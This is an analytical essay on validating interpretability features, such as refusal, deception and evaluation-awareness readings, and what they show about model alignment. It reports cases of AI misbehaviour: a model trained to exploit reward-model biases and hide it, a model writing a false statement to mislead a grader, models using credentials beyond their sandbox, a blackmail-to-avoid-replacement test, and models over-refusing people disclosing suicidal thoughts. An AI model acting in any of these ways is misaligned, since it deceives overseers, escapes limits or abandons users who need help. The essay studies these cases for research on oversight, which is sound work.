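*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes five stages of validation. Researchers state their hypotheses and criteria for success before collecting data, extract candidate features, test them by intervention, retest them on unfamiliar inputs, and measure misses and false alarms in the intended use. A feature that has passed only the firing test is still a candidate and needs to be tested by intervention.

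Munigety demonstrated the stages on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences with the name of the person receiving something. Ten SAE latents, each for one name, had AUCs of 1.00. When Munigety removed the 15 most selective latents together, the model still preferred the right name on 98.4% of prompts, down from 100%.

The contrast is real but probably exaggerated. The AUC test compared prompts in which a name was the answer with prompts that didn't contain the name, so a latent that merely detected "Mary" would also have scored 1.00. Since each latent mainly concerned one name, perhaps only one or two of the 15 mattered on any given prompt.

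The retest after rewording is more informative for refusal. Munigety changed the sentence structure, and the latents still fired strongly. But removing a latent lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 before the rewording. A refusal feature might keep firing when users put their requests in a story, but have much less effect on whether the model declines. Researchers who check only whether the feature fires on new requests would miss this.

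Among the ten latents, the more selective ones tended to have smaller causal effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten latents, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

### Controls that remove the right thing

A matched random direction can be too easy a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of picking that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

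In the strongest case, a direction for the expert's choice clearly affected the explanation, and did so more than a random direction with matched geometry. But Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels recording which option the expert had named, then computed a direction by the same procedure. That direction produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on the expert's choice. The comparison with a random direction had not shown this.

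The standard that Eftekharizadeh proposes counts only the excess over such a control:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention on the variable of interest and $\Delta(I_0)$ the effect of the control. If raising a refusal direction added 40 percentage points of refusals and its control added 28, the evidence for the direction would be the remaining 12.

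To apply this standard to refusal, researchers should shuffle the labels "declined" and "accepted" separately among the harmful requests and among the harmless ones. The control direction then keeps the difference in harm and loses only what is specific to refusal. Most declined requests are harmful and most accepted ones harmless, so shuffling all the labels together would remove both harm and refusal from the control, and a direction that tracks only harm would easily beat it.

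Under this standard, a failed control means "not established" rather than "absent", because it shows only that one intervention, at one place and strength, gave no specific evidence. Passing the control isn't enough either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the intervention and the control had changed the activations by different amounts, which could also explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with this alternative explanation.

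Some refuting results in the table of claims are more decisive than others. If raising F produces no more refusals than its controls do, that counts against "F can produce refusal" only for the strengths and requests tested. A single clear refusal while F is absent is enough to refute the claim that every refusal needs F.

### Comparing the result with a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run a great many tests and deliberately left out the usual correction for doing so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar check. It recommends running the whole analysis again on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as one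 with random weights, and asking how often the result is as good:

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Here $B$ is the number of altered networks, and $k$ is how many of them score at least as high as the real one. With 20 altered networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even this few can be useful.

The paper tested probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review reveal much about its sentiment, and that information remains after passing through random layers.

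A probe for harmful requests should have the same problem, since harmful and harmless requests use different words. If a refusal feature separates declined from accepted requests with an AUC of 0.93, and the same search on random networks reaches 0.90, training has added little that the test can detect. Comparison with random networks is of little use for steering, because a random network can't write a coherent refusal, and almost any feature that produces one in the trained model would beat it.

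*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards chance findings as an easier problem than having several explanations that fit the evidence equally well, as happens with substitute features. In its small example, either of two components, A and B, is enough to copy the input to the output. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because "A does it" and "B does it" are equally simple. But switching on A while the input is off turns on the output, which rules out "only B matters", and the same test on B rules out "only A matters". The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit until they have run tests that separate them.

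The four standards ask for different things, and a claim can meet one while failing another.

| Standard | Main demand | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Wording no stronger than the kind of evidence | Weaken the claim or add an experiment |
| Munigety | Criteria set beforehand, then tests of causation, robustness and use | The feature remains a candidate |
| Eftekharizadeh | A larger effect than a control that lacks only the variable of interest | The claim is "not established" |
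| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Comparison with altered networks, stated uncertainty and a list of rival explanations | The result may be an artefact, or one explanation among several |

A feature that tracks harm but is mislabelled "refusal" could pass most of these checks. The control that removes only refusal is the most likely to expose the mistake, provided that the researchers shuffle the refusal labels separately within the harmful and harmless groups.

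### Could a refusal feature be wrong?

Researchers often say that a model "represents" refusal. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three conditions for such a claim from the philosophy of cognitive science, and gives each a test:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A probe should be able to predict the property from them.
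- **Use.** The model uses that information for its task. Making the information harder to read, while leaving other information alone, should make the output worse.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about an input. Moving the reading towards the truth, again leaving other information alone, should make the output better.

Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition, and accepts that representation will be a matter of degree. The first condition can't be too strict, and Harding requires only that the activations reduce uncertainty enough. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's stricter account, a state carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the state, is 1. A refusal feature with even one false alarm would then not carry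 the information that the model will decline.

The third condition is the hardest to apply to refusal, because researchers must first say what would count as an error. Suppose F fires when a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the model declines to answer. F is wrong if it means "this request should be declined", since the question is harmless, but right if it means "the model will decline".

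On the second reading, F can hardly ever be wrong, because it helps cause the refusal it predicts. A thermostat's temperature reading can be false, but the signal it sends to switch on the boiler can only be ineffective. F could be like that signal, passing on a decision made elsewhere in the model. It might then cause every refusal without representing anything that could be true or false.

The first reading is easier to test. For harmless requests that the model declined, researchers could lower F to its usual level on harmless requests that the model accepted. For harmful requests that the model accepted, they could raise F to its usual level on harmful requests that the model declined. If the model then answered the harmless requests and declined the harmful ones, F's original values would count as misrepresentations under Harding's test.

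However, a feature that only switches refusal on or off would also pass, because setting it correctly improves the outcome too. It would help to check whether the intervention also changed other readings, such as a probe's estimate of how harmful the request is. If F and the estimate of harm always change together, neither label may be more correct. Harding allows for this kind of indeterminacy when properties are closely correlated.

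*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition. It argues that even a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success, so accuracy and error do not by themselves explain success and failure. A feature that marked every request containing an alarming word for refusal might usually be wrong, but could still keep the model from giving dangerous help. This is a good reason not to require a refusal feature to be accurate. However, a researcher who says that a model represents refusal should still be able to say which firings would be mistakes.

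### Is it enough for a feature to be useful?

Some researchers think a feature only has to predict behaviour or help with a practical task. Joshi and colleagues describe the version that Nanda and others proposed in 2025, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that would bring them closer to an ultimate goal and judge progress by results on those tasks. The best argument for this view is that internal measures have a poor record. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and have convincing labels without revealing much about what the model has learned, whereas a monitor's errors are easy to count.

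Munigety gives an example of such counting, assuming that GPT-2 helps draft customer-service replies and gets the name wrong in 2% of them, that each undetected error costs $50, and that each false alarm costs $0.42. Under these assumptions, the best monitor based on SAE latents reduced the expected cost per 1,000 queries from $1,000 to $8.96. The result would change with the assumed costs, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether the latents cause the model's answers.

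Supporters of this view could add that the required mechanism may be impossible to identify. If several explanations always fit the evidence, a company that waits to find the correct one will never deploy a monitor.

Those who require a mechanism reply that success on a chosen task is informative about other cases only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues point to probes that fail on new kinds of data and to edits of a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rewords the question. Suppose a refusal monitor works because most declined requests contain alarming words. It will perform very well until users avoid those words. Counting errors will reveal the weakness only after the monitor has failed, whereas someone who knew why it worked could have predicted the failure.

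*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that anyone who believes a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm, and that anyone who relies on practical benchmarks still needs a null comparison and an estimate of uncertainty.

The disagreement is smaller once the claim is clear. If a company monitors a stable stream of requests and keeps checking the results, it is enough for the feature to be useful. Past error rates are a weaker guide to new kinds of requests or to a retrained model, so knowing the mechanism matters more in those cases. That knowledge doesn't guarantee that the feature will keep working, because researchers also establish mechanisms on a limited set of prompts. The latents in Munigety's experiment had a causal role, but one change of sentence structure more than halved their effect.

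### Auditing a claim about "the refusal feature"

Suppose a paper claims that a latent F "is the refusal feature" of a chat model. It reports these figures, which are made up for this example:

- The researchers searched 16,384 latents using 200 refused harmful and 200 accepted harmless requests. F fired on 188 of the refused requests and 6 of the accepted ones, a separation of 0.91. In 100 searches with shuffled labels, the best separation was 0.21.
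- They then tested F on 400 requests from another source. It fired on at least one token of 144 of 160 refused harmful requests, 26 of 40 accepted harmful ones, 22 of 40 refused harmless ones and 8 of 160 accepted harmless ones.
- Clamping F to its average strength on refused requests made the model decline 22 of 100 harmless requests that it normally answers. They did the same with 20 latents from searches with shuffled labels, at matched size, and none caused more than 4 refusals.
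- Setting F to zero on the 22 refused harmless requests where it had fired led to 5 useful answers. A matched random latent led to 1.
- Copying F's strength from refused requests into similar accepted ones raised the log-odds of refusal by 12% as much as copying the whole activation did.

| Claim | Relevant figures | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanies refusal in this test set | Fires on 94% of declined and 3% of accepted requests | Supported |
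| Predicts refusal on new requests | Fires on 83% of declined and 17% of accepted requests | Supported, but less strongly |
| Tracks refusal rather than harm | Harmful: 90% of refused, 65% of accepted. Harmless: 55% of refused, 5% of accepted | Refuted, because F responds to both |
| Can produce refusal | 22% of harmless requests, against at most 4% for controls | Supported at that rate |
| Is needed for refusal | Silent on 34 of 200 refusals | Refuted as a general claim |
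| Is how the model ordinarily refuses | 12% of the full effect | Refuted for the pairs tested |

Chance alone would rarely produce the first result. None of the 100 shuffled searches came close to the real one, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. The second result is enough to show that F predicts refusal, but F would be a poor refusal detector. If the model declined 1% of requests and nearly all the others were harmless, at most about 17% of F's firings would be on refusals.

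The third row is the strongest evidence against the label. Among harmful requests, F fires on refused ones more often than on accepted ones by 25 percentage points, and among harmless requests the gap is 50 points, so F responds to something that goes with refusal. But F also fires more often on harmful requests than on harmless ones, by 35 points among refused requests and 60 among accepted ones. F seems to track harm at least as much as refusal. Alarming words might also explain part of the 50-point gap among harmless requests.

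Raising F causes refusals, though the model still answered 78 of the 100 requests. The ablation result is much weaker, because the difference between five useful answers and one, out of 22, could easily be chance. The paper therefore has not established that F contributes even to the refusals where it fires.

The figures support the narrower claim that F fires more often on requests this model declines, also responds to harm, and at ordinary strength can make the model decline about one harmless request in five. The 34 refusals on which F did not fire would be the best to examine next, because something else in the model must have produced them.

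## From a validated feature to a claim about a model's alignment

Suppose a company says that its chat model responds well to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, because the model's refusal feature stays silent on a sample of their messages. The argument needs five premises:

1. The feature passed its tests.
2. The messages resemble the requests in those tests.
3. The model has not changed since.
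4. When the feature is silent, the model is not refusing.
5. If the model is not refusing these people, it is responding well to them.

The conclusion is that the model is aligned in this respect. Someone who infers that a model is honest because a deception feature did not activate during an audit is making the same kind of argument.

All five premises have to be true. If each were independently 90% likely, the chance that all of them held would be $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If one were false, the model might still respond well, but the feature would give little evidence that it would.

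"Passed its tests" is ambiguous because different tests support different claims. The company needs a feature that predicts refusals on new messages, so good steering results wouldn't help. The company also doesn't have to show that the feature causes refusals.

### When the messages differ from the test requests

*Risk and Refusal*, a study from October 2026, comes close to testing the company's argument. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each of six open-weight models from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing the few that mentioned suicide or self-harm. On held-out instructions, the directions separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. The researchers then measured the same directions on three sets of social-media posts: 1,504 from a Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection for detecting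 self-harm, and 243 from X that carried a self-harm label.

Such posts contain alarming words, but their writers are typically expressing distress rather than asking for dangerous help, so a refusal can leave them without support. A language-model judge sorted the replies into explicit refusals, softer replies that only referred the person elsewhere or offered sympathy that would fit almost any post, and replies that engaged with what the person had written.

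Only two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, refused often enough for a full test. The AUCs below measure how well the directions separated posts these models refused from posts they engaged with.

| Model | Explicit refusals | All refusals, including softer ones |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.73–0.90 | 0.68–0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88–0.93 | 0.84–0.89 |

The directions carried over fairly well, though less well in Phi-4-mini when softer refusals counted. In GPT-OSS-20B, the AUC for all refusals was 0.83 on the Reddit posts but 0.49 on the self-harm collection, no better than guessing. The second figure comes from only 20 refusals, but its 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.36 to 0.62, is still well below 0.83. A company using that model could have validated its direction almost perfectly on ordinary instructions and then learned nothing from it about the self-harm posts.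 Two other models refused too few posts for any estimate.

The researchers also tested causation in Phi-4-mini and Llama. For each model they took every post it had refused and a similar number that it had engaged with, then removed either the refusal direction or a random one. These are the refusal rates on the Reddit posts:

| Model and type of refusal | No change | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
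|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, explicit | 19.7% | 0.5% | 17.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, all | 35.3% | 18.6% | 31.4% |
| Llama, explicit | 18.6% | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama, all | 34.0% | 0.3% | 30.9% |

The first column shows why the researchers needed to generate new unmodified replies. The models had originally refused half of these posts, but they refused only about 35% the second time. Measured against the original replies, an intervention that did nothing would have seemed to lower the refusal rate by about 15 percentage points.

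The random controls show that these directions contribute to refusals of disclosures, even though no posts about suicide were used to compute them. In Phi-4-mini, however, the effect was almost entirely on explicit refusals, while softer refusals rose slightly, from 15.6% to 18.1%. A company that had validated this direction on explicit refusals could easily miss the other ways the model turns people away.

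The test in Phi-4-mini was not fully independent, because refusals of disclosures had informed the choice of where to intervene. When the researchers repeated the test and chose the location using only ordinary instructions, the direction again removed many more refusals than a random one. The evidence that adding the direction causes refusal is weaker. Adding it made Phi-4-mini refuse 72% of harmless instructions, compared with 4% for a random direction, but 45% of the replies were mostly repetition or non-words. The same intervention made Llama refuse only 10%.

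The best defence of the company's second premise is that the messages don't have to resemble the test requests closely, as the results for Llama show. But the company would have to label replies to real disclosures to find out whether its own model was more like Llama or GPT-OSS-20B, and with those labels it could simply count the refusals. The feature would then be most useful for monitoring later messages that are too numerous to label.

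### When the model changes

Developers often retrain their models, and a feature's readings can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. This happened to the harm reading when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. The remedy is to repeat the tests after every update. This may take less work than starting again, because some tools seem to keep working after further training, though a threshold may need resetting even when the ranking of requests is still accurate.

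Retesting is harder if the developer has used the feature in training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an essay on reading Claude's activations, raises the concern that rewarding a model for benign-looking readings would teach it to satisfy the reader. If a developer penalises a model whenever its deception feature fires, the feature may stop firing because the model has become more honest, or because the model now represents deception in a way the feature doesn't detect, and the readings would be the same in both cases.

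A developer can partly guard against this by keeping some features out of training and using them only for audits. But if the developer keeps retraining until the model passes the audit, it is still selecting for models in which those features don't activate.

### Why silence is weaker evidence than firing

Let $s$ be the share of cases of a concept on which its feature fires, and $f$ the share of other cases on which it fires by mistake. By Bayes' rule, firing multiplies the odds that the concept is present by $s/f$, and silence multiplies them by

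$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Suppose a deception feature fires on $s = 60\%$ of deceptive transcripts and $f = 1\%$ of others, and a transcript has a 10% chance of containing deception. If the feature fires, the odds of deception rise by a factor of 60, which brings the chance to about 87%. If it doesn't fire, the odds fall by a factor of only about 2.5, which brings the chance to about 4%. For the odds to fall by a factor of 60 when it doesn't fire, the feature could miss no more than about 1.7% of deceptive transcripts.

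The false-alarm rate is also much easier to measure than the miss rate. Researchers can run the feature on plenty of text that almost certainly contains no deception, but to measure misses they need cases in which the model is known to deceive. Without such cases, nobody knows how strongly an inactive feature counts as evidence against deception. Finding the feature inactive on more transcripts doesn't necessarily strengthen that evidence, because the dictionary may have no latent for the relevant kind of deception.

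Researchers can create known cases by training a flaw into a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) compares two ways of reading activations, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted flaw. The model first learned from made-up documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's replies during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

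One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder. The other was the authors' own natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser (AV) turns an activation $h$ into a few short passages of text, and the reconstructor (AR) turns the text back into an activation. Training makes the result as close as possible to the original:

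$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert^2$$

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished tools reproduced 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the text leaves out a good deal of the information in them.

An auditing agent, itself a language model, then had to find out why the flawed model behaved as it did. The SAE, trained on general text, did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model biases in general. With the language autoencoder, agents could find the root cause even without access to the model's training data. But this depended on the layer, and the text from a language autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never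 connected them to reward models.

An auditor who had only the SAE, or only the later layer, would have found no sign of a concept that the researchers had put into the model. Planted flaws are therefore very useful for exposing a bad detector, but less useful for certifying a good one. A tool that detected 20 out of 20 planted flaws could still miss up to 14% of such flaws, at 95% confidence. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to detect, and here the training documents had spelled the concept out. Tests with planted flaws also cover only flaws that researchers have thought of.

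A reading can also miss something because the researchers looked at the wrong tokens. The language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a long transcript is impractical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead sampled 50 tokens from each response. In one test, in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the sampled readings showed. If 40 tokens of a 4,000-token response reveal something, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60% of the time. But sampling does not fully explain the gap, because even readings taken right next to the model's statement did not mention the suspicion.

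The researchers also suggest that some information in activations might be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, might be unable to describe that input even though other methods can detect it. This is one reason to use several methods of reading a model.

### When the feature tracks one thing and the claim is about another

Suppose the company has dealt with all of these problems and its model really isn't refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts. It still has to show that the model responds well to them. The researchers behind *Risk and Refusal* had a second judge check each reply against 29 possible faults, including missing signs of suicide risk and giving wrong information about sources of help. They also tried a protocol, developed with clinicians, that told the models how to respond. These are the results for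 Phi-4-mini on the Reddit posts:

| Condition | Refused | Had at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 71.4% |
| Clinicians' protocol, with labels describing the post | 1.7% | 2.9% |

Removing the direction and adding the protocol both weakened the model's refusal signal and reduced refusals. One change was followed by many more faulty replies and the other by very few. A weaker refusal signal alone therefore doesn't show whether the replies became better or worse.

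The researchers then measured how far the protocol had lowered the refusal reading and added that amount back while the protocol was still in place. In Phi-4-mini, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a fault. With a random change of the same size, the refusal rate was 1.1%. So most of the protocol's benefit in Phi-4-mini did not come from lowering refusal. In Llama, adding the amount back did not restore refusals at all.

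The protocol's success is probably somewhat overstated, because its instructions included several things that the checklist rewards, such as acknowledging the danger and naming a crisis line. In addition, the judge was a language model. Neither point supports the company's case, because removing the direction increased faulty replies in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

The company's best response would be to claim only that its model seldom turns these people away. That claim doesn't depend on how good the replies are, and a refusal feature is at least relevant to it. To support the broader claim, the company would have to assess the replies themselves.

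### Concepts that no reply reveals

Developers can always measure refusal without a refusal feature, by counting how often a model declines requests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when the model worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. Counting is not always enough for deception or evaluation awareness (a model's representation of its situation as a test). A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and may then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

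Researchers can't sort replies into "aware" and "unaware", so they create situations in which awareness should be more or less likely and check whether the reading changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in three ways with Claude Opus 4.6. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 sampled readings indicated awareness.

- **Tests and ordinary use.** The reading exceeded 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, the reading flagged two.
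- **More realistic wording.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The reading fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.
- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't. Pushing along this direction raised the reading on all six evaluations tried, and pushing against it lowered the reading.

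The three results together are good evidence that the reading responds to something connected with being tested. It is less certain whether it responds to the model's suspicion of being tested or only to the topic of testing. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the reading may not separate the two, much as a harm feature can be mistaken for a refusal feature. Researchers could address this in a similar way, by comparing ordinary conversations about tests with realistic tests that never mention testing.

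The percentages also mean little by themselves, because 50 readings give each transcript 50 chances of a false alarm. The researchers say their measure is best for comparing conditions, and that a result of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

Agreement between independent methods can replace some of the missing labels. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool to check a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The readings suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on it. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much features affect a particular output, supported this explanation by showing that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

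Two methods can still miss the same things. Both of these used the same model's activations, and Claude models wrote the summaries that started the language autoencoder's training and graded many of its outputs. Agreement would be more convincing if the methods had less in common, for example if one used only the model's behaviour.

The most direct substitute for a label is an intervention with a predictable result. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the language autoencoder's text, the model represented even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers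 more often than when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting the right word. This is stronger evidence than any of the correlations above that the text described something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

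### Internal readings in developers' audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian. The autoencoders' readings had mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only plausible cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

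This is a good use of an unvalidated reading. The researchers used the readings to decide where to look, and the evidence for the explanation came from the data. They could have tested the explanation directly by retraining the model without the faulty examples.

Treating the text as a record of the model's thoughts would be riskier. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that activations encode Claude's thoughts, but the text is often wrong about what the model has just read. For example, it may name a historical source that does not appear in the passage. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These findings cover only claims about the input, which the researchers could check, so they don't show how often the text is wrong about what the model suspects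 or intends.

The main claims from these audits have quite different support.

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty training examples made Opus 4.6 switch languages | Readings, then a search of the training data | Correlation |
| Opus 4.6 relied on its own sum over the tool's | Readings and attribution graphs | Estimated causal effects |
| A represented reward affected which number Opus 4.6 gave | Steering with edited text, against a random vector | Intervention, in an artificial task |
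| Readings of evaluation awareness respond to signs of a test | Changed prompts and steering | Intervention on what should cause the reading |
| Claude Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader | Readings from a training transcript | Correlation |

In the last case, the task forbade macros. Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. According to the readings, this line was meant to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone who reads the script can see the false statement, so the readings were needed only for the claim about intent, which no intervention tested.

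System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also use SAE features. *Section 4b*, a summary of the alignment assessment for Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and monitored features for deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. *White-Box Interpretability*, which covers the same assessment, lists feature labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It also reports that Anthropic found the important features using gradient attributions, which estimate causal effects without changing the features. Feature monitoring is correlational, so a guilt feature that fires while a model breaks a rule might mean that the model represents its own action as wrong, or only that the situation resembles stories about wrongdoing.

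Some later claims are stronger. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly for a user. Features that fire during such actions could support the claim that the model represents the actions as transgressive. To show that this representation affects the model's behavior, researchers would have to change it and see whether the reckless actions became more or less common.

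Anthropic has run at least one such experiment on evaluation awareness. According to allthings.how, suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, and Anthropic said the finding needed further work. If losing this awareness caused the increase, ordinary tests had made the model look more honest than it was. Some of the increase might instead have come from disturbing the model's internals in general, and repeating the experiment with random directions of the same size would show how much.

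Internal evidence is only one part of Anthropic's case for its models. The *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings into eight claims. One claim is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely, and the alignment assessment is one of four lines of support for it. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Setting out the premises this way shows which conclusions would be weaker if a reading of the internal evidence turned out to be wrong.

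Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" for Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

Better internal evidence would matter most for a model like Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a model from outside systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did,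 which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The drop from 39% could mean that the model is better behaved or that it is better at recognising tests. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by suppressing its evaluation awareness and running the scenarios again, with random directions as controls. If suppressing awareness raised the rate well above 3.1% and the random directions did not, recognising the test would explain part of the improvement. If the rate stayed the same, that would support the explanation that the model is better behaved, provided the researchers could show that the suppression had worked. An inactive awareness feature would not be enough to show this, because the model might still represent the test in a way the feature misses.
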